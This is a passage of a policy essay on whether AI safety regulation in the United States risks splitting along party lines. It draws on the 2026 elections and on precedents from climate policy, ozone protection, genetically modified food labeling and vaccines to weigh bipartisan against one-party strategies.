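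Trahan's position shows how far Democrats have shifted. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she writes that the FRONTIER Act's requirements "once felt like the best we could hope for" and are now a minimum. Her revised bill would place independent evaluators inside the largest companies and require reports of near misses as well as serious incidents. If a developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk, the government could order it to fix the problem or pause the model. Trahan says the bill would turn a bipartisan consensus into law, but the power to pause models goes well beyond the bill that Republicans sponsored in July, and some of them may not support her version.

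Her bill has much in common with Amodei's plan, which gives conservatives a new line of attack. In *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, the conservative writer Lowe Doescher (2026) had already complained in September that Democrats "marched in lockstep" behind the heads of the leading AI companies. This differs from the complaint in 2024, when Republicans accused the Biden administration of forcing left-wing ideas on AI developers.

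### What the 2026 elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three undecided at the start of December, and 56 Senate seats. They also won six governorships from Republicans, bringing their total to 30, and gained full control of six more states.

Trahan thinks it is obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won. An exit poll for NBC gives her some support: 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress (Hendrix, 2026, *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'*). But the question combined AI with data centers, and much of the campaigning was about data centers. The winning candidates for governor of Texas and senator from South Carolina both supported a moratorium on them, according to *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation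 Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026). Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, did call for a federal agency to regulate frontier models, but he also campaigned on a public "AI dividend".

Hashim (2026), by contrast, argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the election result makes a strong federal law much more likely, even though AI did not decide most votes. He expects Congress to pass one in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. An industry-funded super PAC lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups that favor safety rules did well. Members of Congress therefore have less reason to fear the industry's money.

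Democrats have 56 senators, so they need only four Republicans to end debate and could get a bill to Trump's desk with hardly any Republican support. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted. Hashim thinks Trump may sign, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who steered him. Before the election, Basu thought federal regulation was unlikely before 2029, whichever party won. The election has weakened the case for that forecast, but the forecast rested on Trump's veto, which he still has.

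Democrats haven't decided how to use their majority to address AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own powers. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer has not taken a position on the idea.

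The state results may also make preemption more partisan. California, New York and Illinois, all under Democratic control, have passed the main laws on frontier models. If newly Democratic states copy them, more of the laws that preemption would cancel will be Democratic, and fewer Republican governors will have rules of their own to defend. Republican resistance to preemption would then probably weaken, and that resistance is one of the better reasons to doubt a clean party split.

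### Britain

Britain's two traditional governing parties differ less over AI safety. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government held the first global summit on AI safety in 2023 and founded an institute to test frontier models. Labour kept the institute after winning power in 2024, although, like the Trump administration, it took the word "safety" out of the name. In a Prime Minister's Office statement of 30 November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight and independent checks. Sunak had preferred to wait before legislating, while Labour promised in 2024 to bind the developers of the most powerful models by law, but Labour has also waited since taking office. Business Quarter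 reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

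## How harmful would it be if only one party backed AI safety?

If the parties split over AI safety, Democrats will probably support binding laws while Republican leaders support voluntary measures or none. Many AI safety advocates think that would be a disaster. Others think it would be worth having one party that truly cared about the issue, even if the other then opposed it. Climate policy has a long record that we can use to test both views, and some of the most useful evidence is very recent.

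### Gridlock, reversal and unwelcome evidence

The most obvious harm would be gridlock, since one party can rarely pass a federal law alone. Egan and Mullin argue that a policy also needs support from both parties to last, because the parties are so evenly matched.

A policy that does pass may not survive the next change of power, and even expecting its repeal is harmful. A company that thinks a testing rule will disappear in two years has little reason to hire specialists to comply with it, and a scientist has little reason to leave a good job for an agency that may close.

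A party split can also make officials unwilling to accept evidence. Suppose government testers find that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If Republicans have spent years calling such tests a Democratic scheme, a Republican official who acts on the result would seem to admit that Democrats were right.

Something similar has happened with climate science. In 2009, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which gave it a legal basis for regulating them. The agency withdrew that finding in February 2026 and then repealed its vehicle emissions standards, according to *USA*, an assessment by Climate Action Tracker, which rates governments' climate policies. The withdrawal also makes it harder for a later president to restore the rules, so a reversal can leave a policy in a weaker position than before the policy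 began.

Trump's first administration took steps to weaken climate expertise across federal agencies. Similar cuts at CAISI would be especially damaging, because the government can't learn what a model is able to do without people who know how to test it. Still, Trump's change of position after the debut of Mythos suggests that evidence can persuade an administration if it is alarming enough.

### What a committed party could offer

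In 2019, members of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether donors worried about AI should fund Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate who was open to arguments about AI catastrophe. In the discussion, *X-risk dollars → Andrew Yang?*, a participant called Ben feared that people would see AI safety as "a standard debate between republicans and democrats". Ben also did not want the public to link AI safety to Yang's best-known claim, that automation was already a major threat to jobs.

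The reply was apparently by Kyle Bogosian, who posted as kbog and rated the 2020 candidates in *Candidate Scoring System recommendations for the Democratic presidential primaries*. The commenter thought a party split was unlikely and, all else equal, would have preferred neutrality, but argued that a split would not be so bad. Much major policy has come from partisan efforts. A party can pass laws when it has a majority and can still win small changes inside agencies when it doesn't. Donors can also keep working outside government, as they have on abortion and the environment. The commenter wrote that a bipartisan idea is "more agreeable, but also more likely to be ignored."

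The slow progress of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in 2026 fits that remark fairly well.

Another participant in the 2019 debate opposed drawing politicians' attention to AI at all, arguing mainly that they could do little good and would probably make matters worse if they acted. That objection is much weaker now that legislators can choose among detailed proposals for testing, audits and incident reports, and some states have passed such laws.

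A party also chooses a presidential candidate. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, an essay urging people to spend time on the next campaign, argues that a sincerely concerned president could "easily slow development and force safety measures". "Easily" is too strong, given what courts and Congress can block. Advocates also wouldn't need a partisan split, because both parties will hold primaries and they could look for a concerned candidate in each.

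### Climate laws with and without a united party

When Barack Obama took office in 2009, Democrats also controlled both chambers of Congress. They tried to pass the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped national greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. So many House Democrats voted against it that it passed only with Republican help. In the Senate, supporters had to work as hard to win over doubtful Democrats as Republicans, and the bill died in 2010.

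Climate policy then depended largely on who was president. Obama used executive action to limit carbon pollution from power plants, raise fuel-economy standards and cut the government's own emissions. Trump overturned many of these policies. Biden issued orders on his first day to reverse Trump's and began rejoining the Paris Agreement, the 2015 international climate accord. Trump reversed federal policy again in his second term.

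Democrats passed a major climate law in 2022, the Inflation Reduction Act, without any Republican votes. The Senate was split 50–50, so they needed every Democrat, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. Manchin won concessions that environmental-justice groups opposed, but the groups' allies in Congress voted for the bill anyway. Egan and Mullin credit the party's new unity. Unions and environmental groups were fighting each other less, and advocates had turned from persuading reluctant politicians to mobilizing voters who already cared. Growing polarization had helped make climate a priority for Democrats.

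This is the best evidence for relying on a committed party. Democrats had as many as 60 votes in the Senate while Waxman-Markey was failing, and they passed a climate law 12 years later with 50. The party was more united by then, but the 2022 law was also easier to vote for because it mostly paid people to use clean energy instead of capping emissions. Democrats passed it through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Senate rules keep most other matters out of such bills, so a requirement to test frontier models would probably not qualify.

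Democrats' position on AI in 2026 looks more like their position on climate in 2009 than in 2022. In August, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) described one-off proposals, usually from the party's left flank, that had not caught on with other Democrats in Congress. The party has since become more vocal about AI and won both chambers, but Waxman-Markey failed despite a large Democratic majority. If voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause before Democrats agree on a bill, the policy will face partisan opposition without having a united party behind it.

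### What Congress cut in 2025

Republicans also used reconciliation to pass Trump's tax and spending bill in July 2025, less than three years after Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act. The House vote was 218 to 214, Utility Dive reported, so two more Republican defections would have defeated the bill.

The estimates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and are in two parts. The second part covers vehicles, homes and fuels. A minus sign means Congress increased the subsidy.

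| Tax credits in the 2022 law | What Congress did in 2025 | Estimated savings through 2033 or 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles (three credits) | Ended them for vehicles acquired after September 2025 | $189.7 billion |
| New clean power plants (two credits) | Set early deadlines for wind and solar, but gave other sources until 2033 to start construction | $152.2 billion |
| Home energy (three credits) | Ended them by mid-2026 | $104.0 billion |
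| Manufacturing clean-energy parts | Phased it out sooner for wind parts and critical minerals | $48.8 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept it, with restrictions on foreign entities | None |
| Carbon capture | Raised payments for reused carbon | −$10.9 billion |
| Clean fuels, including small biodiesel producers | Extended the main credit through 2029 | −$25.7 billion |

Congress ended the vehicle and home credits altogether. For the electricity and manufacturing credits, the savings are about half of what official estimators in 2023 expected from full repeal. This comparison is rough because the estimators have since changed their methods and assumptions. American Action Forum's *Evaluating the OBBBA’s Energy Provisions* puts the net revenue from all the energy changes at about $499 billion over ten years.

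Egan and Mullin expected clean-energy jobs in Republican areas to give Republican politicians a reason to protect climate spending. That happened only for some industries. Nuclear and geothermal companies kept many of their incentives, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress’s “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025), and makers of farm-based fuels got more. Wind and solar lost heavily, although Republican states produce a lot of both.

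The cuts did not undo everything. A 2026 analysis published by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy modeled the power sector from 2025 to 2035, with the 2025 cuts and without Biden's power-plant rules. In that scenario, the sector still achieved 74 percent of the new clean capacity and 67 percent of the emissions reductions expected under Biden's policies. These figures overstate how much of the 2022 law's effect survived, because they include clean plants that companies would have built without it. The model also leaves out many of the Trump administration's other actions, such as freezing permits and stopping work on projects. Climate Action Tracker expects economy-wide emissions in 2030 to be 14 to 15 percent higher than it projected under Biden, though still at least 20 percent below their 2005 level.

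Initial bipartisan support does not guarantee that a policy will last. Both parties supported the UN's 1992 framework treaty on climate change, but the Trump administration is withdrawing the United States from it, effective February 2027. Several Republican-led states have also cut back clean-energy programs from the 1990s and early 2000s, when Republican officials often supported or led such efforts. A bipartisan AI law could likewise be weakened or abandoned if the parties divided after it passed.

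### Can hostility weaken a law that stays in force?

A policy can also fail without being repealed. Grant, Jorgenson and colleagues (2026), in *The Long Shadow of Partisan Hostility*, compared how much carbon dioxide 20,115 fossil-fuel power plants in 92 democracies emitted per unit of electricity. After controlling for other influences, they found higher emission rates in countries with more affective polarization, meaning that partisans disliked each other more. Emission rates were 11 percent below average in Uruguay, the least polarized country, and nearly 8 percent above average in Poland, the most polarized.

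The researchers also found that climate policies did less to reduce plants' emissions in countries with more political hostility, and that government-owned plants were especially likely to emit more. Don Grant, the senior author, suggests in CU Boulder's *Political polarization can spur CO2 emissions, stymie climate action* that rival coalitions obstruct each other's policies and that utilities shut out environmental groups, so plants face less pressure.

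A comparison of countries cannot prove that hostility causes the emissions. Poland's politics and power plants differ from Uruguay's in many ways, and the study may not have controlled for all of them. It also measures how much partisans dislike each other, rather than whether a climate law had support from one party or two. The United States already ranks near the top for hostility, so even a bipartisan AI law might be weakly enforced there. Britain was an exception, closing its last coal plant in September 2024 despite its bitter politics, and Grant credits politicians who presented the change as a national effort.

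### An invented example over 12 years

A bipartisan law is harder to pass but likely to last longer, and a simple calculation shows how advocates might weigh the two. Suppose a bipartisan testing law has a 20 percent chance of passing and then stays in force for all 12 years. A one-party law has a 40 percent chance of passing and lasts four years. It then survives the next change of power, and so the remaining eight years, with probability *s*. The expected years of protection are:

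*bipartisan law: 0.2 × 12 = 2.4*

*one-party law: 0.4 × (4 + 8s) = 1.6 + 3.2s*

The two are equal when *s* is 0.25. The one-party law gives 1.6 expected years if it is certain to fall after four years, and 3.2 if it has an even chance of surviving.

This calculation counts every year as equally dangerous. If all the danger falls in the first four years, later repeal does no harm. The bipartisan law then gives 0.8 useful years (0.2 × 4) and the one-party law gives 1.6 (0.4 × 4), whatever the value of *s*. More generally, let *w* be the share of the danger that falls in the first four years. The one-party law is better when *s* is greater than *(0.5 − w) / (1 − w)*.

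| Share of the danger in the first four years | Chance of survival at which the two laws are equal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44% |
| 33% (danger spread evenly) | 25% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 0% |

Once half of the danger comes early, the one-party law does at least as well even if repeal is certain.

The answer depends on whether advocates can try again after failing and on how much compromise weakens the law. Suppose advocates who fail to get a bipartisan law can try again four years later, with another 20 percent chance, but a one-party campaign ruins any later attempt. The second try adds 1.28 expected years (0.8 × 0.2 × 8), for a total of 3.68. The one-party law would then need a 65 percent chance of surviving to match that total. But compromise could weaken the bipartisan law. If that law prevented only half as much harm as the one-party law, a single attempt at it would be worth 1.2 expected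 years, less than a one-party law that was certain to fall.

Climate policy gives only a loose idea of what *s* might be. The Inflation Reduction Act stayed intact for less than the four years assumed here, but a good part of it survived after that. The Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed without Republican votes in 2010, survived a determined repeal attempt in 2017, when millions of people had insurance through it. A testing law would have no such group of beneficiaries, but it might still be hard to repeal because repeal would usually need 60 Senate votes too.

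### Short timelines, other countries and the companies

Many AI safety advocates expect the most dangerous period to come soon, which in the example favors a one-party law. But a party can only help if it is in power then. *Making a conservative case for alignment*, an essay from around the time of Trump's 2024 victory, argued that Republicans would govern during "what will almost certainly be a critical period" for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). It recommended winning over Republican lawmakers.

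Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and Democrats alone cannot override him. Suppose the 12 years begin in January 2027 and a one-party law has to wait two years for a new president. It would then cover only two of the four most dangerous years, for an expected 0.8 years of protection (0.4 × 2). A bipartisan law that passed at once would also give 0.8, so the one-party law would lose its advantage. If the danger peaks before 2029, a law passed in time would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

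A partisan split would probably do the most damage to international agreements. If the United States asked China to limit the training of its most powerful models, it would have to offer limits of its own, and Chinese leaders would want to know whether the next president would keep them. The American record on climate would give them reason for doubt. Democratic presidents joined the Paris Agreement twice, and Trump left it twice. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to approve one. Even then, a later president might withdraw, as Trump is doing from the 1992 climate treaty. An agreement that only one party supports may therefore fail long before a president withdraws from it, because other countries expect it to end and offer little in return.

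Companies could soften the effect of repeal by voluntarily keeping up safety measures. AI developers continued to work with the government's testers after Trump revoked the Biden AI order. They also have their own reasons to stop a model from attacking their customers. The laws in California and New York would still apply unless Congress overrode them.

But a testing law would probably leave less behind than the Inflation Reduction Act did. A wind farm keeps producing clean power after its tax credit ends, whereas a safety test covers only one model and has to be repeated for the next. Trained staff, secure facilities and published test methods would last longer. Companies are most likely to keep the measures that take little money or time. Without a law, a company that delays a risky release can't be sure its competitors will wait too.

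## What keeps a risk out of party politics?

AI safety advocates often cite climate change as a precedent, but we can't tell from one case which of its features drove the parties apart. Scientists warned about the ozone layer in much the same way, and the Senate approved a treaty to protect it with no votes against. Americans have also fought over genetically modified food, the HPV vaccine, and COVID-19, but only some of those disputes divided them by party.

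### The ozone treaty

In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from the sun's harmful rays. The industry reacted much as fossil fuel companies later did. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* describes an aggressive campaign to discredit the theory. An executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told senators it was "purely speculative." Consumers believed the scientists and cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978, the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential sprays.

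Ronald Reagan's administration was at first skeptical of further limits on CFCs. In 1985, researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 to ask Reagan to seek deep cuts. His cabinet was split. Paul Gigot, a White House fellow, warned in a memo that the administration could end up "allied with Germany's Green Party". A conservative today might have a similar worry about siding with AI safety advocates.

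An analysis by Reagan's economists helped win the argument for the Montreal Protocol, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024). The economists were skeptical at first, but they calculated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut in CFCs would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. Reagan overruled the treaty's opponents in June 1987, and the White House chose not to publicize his decision. He praised the treaty publicly once countries had agreed on it. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, testified that Reagan was the first head of state to endorse it. The Senate approved it unanimously in March 1988.

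By then DuPont had changed sides. It was making progress on substitutes, and Sunstein thinks it also saw a chance to beat foreign competitors. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) stresses that the few companies making the harmful chemicals also had replacements ready or in development. Oil companies had no comparable replacements. European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and that this explained Reagan's support for controls. David Sacks makes a similar charge against Anthropic, but the ozone treaty worked regardless of the companies' motives.

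Sunstein attributes the Montreal Protocol's success mainly to its costs and benefits, rather than to who argued for it. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, while prominent analyses found that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the country far more than it would gain. On this view, the political parties agreed because the remedy was cheap. Britain's behavior fits this explanation, since it exported a lot of CFCs and resisted controls for years.

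Bipartisan agreement has weakened a little since 1988, when no senator voted no. In 2022, the Senate voted 69–27 for an amendment limiting another group of refrigerants, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *US ratifies global phase out of HFCs* reported. That was still a broad bipartisan majority.

### Genetically modified food

An issue can stay out of party politics even when the public distrusts the experts. In 2014, 88 percent of the scientists Pew Research Center surveyed said genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. But in 2016, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats told Pew that such food was worse for people's health.

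In 1992, the first Bush administration decided that most genetically modified foods needed no special approval, and the Clinton administration kept that policy. Consumer and environmental groups objected, but neither party's leaders took up the issue. Food and biotechnology companies fought mandatory labels state by state. They spent about $46 million to defeat a 2012 California ballot measure, which still won almost 49 percent of the vote.

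When Vermont passed a labeling law anyway, a Republican and a Democratic senator wrote a federal law that overrode it. Congress passed it in 2016, by 63–30 in the Senate and 306–117 in the House. The law traded preemption for a national rule, much as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed for AI ten years later. The labeling rule was weak, since companies could put the information behind a code that shoppers had to scan. Keeping a dispute out of party politics doesn't guarantee a strong policy, and may make it easier for an industry to get a weak one.

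### Two vaccines against cancer-causing viruses

In 2006, federal regulators approved Gardasil, a vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV), which is sexually transmitted and causes cervical cancer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended it for girls aged 11 to 12. Dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it for school, and all but one rejected the idea. A few years earlier, states had required schoolchildren to get a vaccine for hepatitis B, another sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer, without a political fight.

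Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame the political fight over the HPV vaccine on its manufacturer, Merck. The company sought fast-track approval, which limited the vaccine to girls at first and produced headlines about promiscuity. It then paid for a national lobbying campaign by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. Perry ordered the vaccine for schoolgirls, reporters discovered the contributions, and the Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it.

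The hepatitis B vaccine had gone through state health boards, which rarely make the news. Parents heard about it from their pediatricians, whereas many first heard about Gardasil, an HPV vaccine, from reports of a political fight. In experiments by Kahan and others, people with opposing values disagreed more about HPV vaccination after reading balanced information. But they also gave great weight to public health experts, and tended to agree when they had the same impression of what those experts thought.

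Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, reported that only 33 percent of adolescent girls and 7 percent of boys had completed the HPV series, while hepatitis B coverage stayed at about 90 percent. The gap overstates the effect of the controversy, because schools required the hepatitis B vaccine but mostly did not require the HPV vaccine. A quiet campaign might have failed once parents learned what the HPV vaccine was for. But Rhode Island added it to its school requirements through the ordinary administrative process in 2015, and religious groups had said they would not oppose the vaccine's approval if states did not make it compulsory.

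Opposition to requiring HPV vaccination has lasted. *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States* lists only Virginia, Rhode Island, Hawaii and the District of Columbia as having a requirement. In *Context-specific strategies for enhancing HPV vaccination*, one person interviewed about the policy said that people resisted the mandate more than anything else.

Merck was also a poor first messenger. In a 2007 poll described in *How Did We Get Here*, about 70 percent of Americans agreed that drug companies put profits ahead of people. AI companies that warn about their own products face similar suspicion.

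### COVID-19

Politicians and health officials began talking about COVID-19 at almost the same time, and party leaders soon disagreed about how dangerous it was. They also gave conflicting cues about the vaccines. The Trump administration paid to speed up vaccine development, but Kamala Harris said in an October 2020 debate that she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it, not because Trump did.

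Between May and September 2020, the share of Democrats who told Pew they would get vaccinated fell from 79 to 58 percent. Among Republicans it fell from 65 to 44 percent, so the gap stayed at 14 points. The Biden administration took over the vaccination campaign in January 2021. By that September, 90 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans had received at least one dose, according to the health research organization KFF. This 32-point gap is not strictly comparable with the earlier one, because KFF asked people whether they had been vaccinated, while Pew had asked whether they intended to be.

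Before the pandemic, Democrats and Republicans got vaccinated at roughly equal rates, according to polls cited in *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* (Motta, 2023). Motta connects the later split to misinformation and to Republican politicians and news outlets that played down the disease. Vaccine makers wanted everyone to buy their product, so they can't have caused this split the way oil companies may have caused the one over climate.

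The COVID-19 vaccines began as a Republican president's project, but many Republicans refused them. Trump's order on voluntary AI testing is therefore weak evidence that Republicans will accept such testing under the next Democratic president.

### How the cases compare

| Issue | Who spoke first | Party leaders | Industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Two chemists | Reagan and senators of both parties backed the treaty | Fought the science, then supported limits | Senate approved the treaty unanimously |
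| Modified food | Federal regulators, then consumer groups | Few took a strong position | Fought state labeling laws | Party gap of 1 point on health effects |
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Health officials | Took little part | No national campaign for mandates | About 90% coverage |
| HPV vaccine | Health officials and the manufacturer | A Republican governor ordered it and a Republican legislature overturned the order | Paid for a lobbying campaign | Nearly all legislatures that considered a mandate rejected it |
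| COVID-19 vaccines | Presidents and health officials | Gave conflicting cues | Wanted wide use | Party gap of 32 points in doses |

The parties can split over a policy even when industry supports it, and industry opposition didn't split them over genetically modified food. The cost of the remedy matters, as does whether people first meet the issue as a dispute between groups they already know. But these cases are few and weren't chosen at random, so a pattern found in them could disappear if nuclear power or gun control were added.

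AI safety resembles ozone protection in that a few large companies would bear most of the direct cost. But DuPont could sell a substitute for CFCs, whereas an AI company that holds back a dangerous model may have nothing equally profitable to sell. AI is also much harder to keep out of public view than a vaccine on a health board's agenda, because presidents talk about it often and more than a billion people use it.

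### Messengers from both parties

Many advocates want AI safety to have trusted spokespeople on both sides. The best evidence for this approach comes from COVID-19. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries*, Flores, Cole and colleagues (2022) surveyed 12,955 people in the United States and six other countries. Respondents read about policies from politicians on the left, politicians on the right, both together or nonpartisan experts. People preferred a policy when it came from their own side's politicians, but policies from both sides together or from experts had wider support. This agrees with Merkley and Stecula's finding that a consensus cue did not polarize people over climate change.

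When party leaders have already split, a messenger from the reluctant party may still help persuade its voters. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Pink, Chu and colleagues showed each of 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans either an endorsement of the vaccine by Republican leaders, one by Democratic leaders, or neutral material. Those who saw the Republican endorsement reported vaccination intentions 5.7 percent higher than the neutral group and 7 percent higher than the group that saw the Democratic endorsement. The effect is useful but small compared with the gap between the parties by then.

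Experts can also lose their reputation for neutrality. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 85 percent in April 2020 to 61 percent in late 2023. AI researchers who become publicly identified with one side of a political fight could lose trust in the same way.

Merck recruited a women's health group and a conservative governor as messengers, which looked balanced, but its campaign collapsed after reporters found that the company had paid both. A Republican senator who fears AI will be a more durable ally than one whose support follows a donation. But that senator will also want something in return, perhaps tougher export controls or looser rules on other uses of AI, which will make the bill harder for some Democrats to support.

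### Does it help to challenge partisan expectations?

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment on what happens when someone doesn't hold the views people expect of their party. Each of 1,983 Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it briefly with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's party or of the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant. Using a chatbot let them vary party and opinion separately, which is hard to do with real people.

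They compared each group with participants whose chatbot came from their own party and agreed with them. The two most relevant measures, both on 100-point scales, were affective polarization (how much warmer people felt toward their own party than toward the other) and how far apart people thought the two parties were on the issue.

| Chatbot | Change in affective polarization | Change in perceived distance between the parties |
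|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 | −4.6 |

Agreement from an opponent reduced the first measure by about 11 percent from its average of 47.5 before the conversation, and the second by about 19 percent from 49.5. Meeting an opponent who agreed made people like the other party more, while meeting a member of their own party who disagreed mainly made them like their own party less. Among Republicans, only agreement from an opponent had significant effects.

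At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey, and almost all the effects had disappeared. The exception was that people who had talked to a dissenter from their own party still thought the party's members were further from their own view. That might help a Republican who favors AI testing hold that position without assuming the party shares it, although Kim and colleagues do not report whether the effect lasted among Republicans.

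The results apply only in part to AI safety. Participants did not change their minds about the issue, so the experiment offers no evidence that an unexpected ally wins votes for a policy. It also had no control group without a conversation, and a short chat with a machine differs from months of news about a senator who breaks with the party. Participants enjoyed these conversations less than agreement from their own side, so few people would seek them out. The experiment does give some reason to show Republicans repeatedly that Democrats share a concern Republicans already have, since the effect of a single encounter wears off.

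### Agencies at a distance from the president

If voters judge a safety test by who is president, moving the testers further from the White House might protect it from partisanship. Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025), in *Politics of Food*, tested part of this idea with 5,566 Democrats. Under both Trump and Biden, the EPA had defended spraying citrus trees with an antibiotic and cited the same scientific evidence, so the researchers could truthfully attribute identical arguments to the agency under either president.

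When the text and photograph showed Biden, 28.6 percent of participants wanted the spraying to stay legal, compared with 21.1 percent when they showed Trump. Participants also trusted the agency's evaluation less under Trump and gave more of a $1 bonus to a group opposing the spraying (39 cents, compared with 34 cents under Biden). The amount they were willing to pay for orange juice did not change overall.

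The president's name mattered less than the dispute itself. In a third group, which read neither the critics' warnings nor the EPA's defense, 46.9 percent wanted the spraying to stay legal. Support was 18 points lower among those who read both sides with Biden named as president, and another 7.5 points lower among those who read them with Trump named instead.

The experiment shows the problem, but it doesn't test how people would react to an agency that seemed unconnected to any president, because every version of the EPA's case named one. The sample also contained no Republicans. The researchers' analysis of television news from 2009 to 2024 is more useful. When a program mentioned a regulation by an executive agency, it also named the president's administration within 15 seconds in 40 percent of cases. For formally independent agencies, the figure was 34 percent, so formal independence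 seems to weaken the association with the president only slightly.

State health boards do better because few people watch them, and because legislatures gave them authority over vaccines long ago. No comparable body has authority over frontier AI, so Congress would first have to create one publicly. Independence from the president also makes an agency less accountable. An agency that can block a powerful model makes decisions about jobs, military strength and free speech, and voters may reasonably want an elected official to answer for those decisions. A president also doesn't have to respect an agency's independence. In February 2025, Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major regulations to the White House for review.

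### Shared measurements and incident reports

Another proposal is to give both parties the same facts. If one laboratory uses published methods to test every model, and companies have to report accidents, it is harder for politicians to choose their own evidence.

The ozone case suggests that measurement can help. Major scientific assessments in 1986 and 1988 helped settle whether CFCs were depleting ozone, and the economists' calculation gave officials who disliked regulation a reason to accept it. But Reagan's advisers were a small group who had to reach a decision. Among the public, the parties divided over COVID-19 despite daily counts of cases and deaths, and Kahan's participants moved further apart after reading balanced information about the HPV vaccine. Measurement seems most likely to help before people associate the issue with a group, and with officials who will be blamed for mistakes.

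Aviation offers a model for AI incident reports. Pilots and controllers can describe near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. AI companies might report more freely under a similar arrangement, but confidential reports would do less than public ones to inform voters or shame a careless company. If reports are public and only a few companies are honest, those companies will look the least safe, and their competitors' political allies can use the reports against them.

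### Different words for different audiences

Advocates could also describe the same policy differently to different people, perhaps as national security to conservatives and as corporate accountability to progressives. A reader replying to an article in Transformer argued that mass unemployment and extinction would horrify the populist right if advocates used its language and priorities. The same reader doubted that a purely left-wing movement could influence a right-wing administration.

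There is little evidence that changing the wording alone keeps a risk out of party politics. In Campbell and Kay's experiment, Republicans were more willing to believe a climate forecast when the remedy relied on the market, but Campbell and Kay had changed the policy itself, not just its description. A conservative who opposes a new federal agency will probably still oppose it if it is given a patriotic name.

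Tailored messages also reach people they weren't meant for. If a group tells progressives that AI companies are greedy and tells conservatives that those companies must beat China, both audiences can find both messages online. *The current AI strategic landscape* calls for a movement that includes everyone, though its left-wing author has "zero interest in pretending to be conservative". The essay suggests that people on each side speak honestly for themselves and support one another without merging. Advocates who do this give up some control over the message but avoid the charge of manipulation.

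### One cause or many?

The main strategic dispute of 2026 is about what else the movement should talk about. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* compares its members to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the earth and then posts constantly about zoning. People would start to doubt that the asteroid was real. The essay accepts that AI safety is political, since it requires laws and treaties, but wants advocates to keep quiet about everything that the goal doesn't require. It proposes three rules:

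- Organizations should take no positions outside AI safety and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety.
- The more public someone's role is, the more that person should keep other causes private.
- Advocates should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

The essay's best argument is that voicing an unrelated opinion offends some potential supporters without helping the cause. One commenter cited Richard Stallman as a counterexample, saying that the software activist posts about dozens of issues without making anyone doubt his concern about the climate. The essay's author replied that Stallman's poor communication had repeatedly hurt his own causes. Another commenter thought avoiding the left had already done harm, because safety-minded people who lacked the left's distrust of business went to work for AI companies and helped them compete.

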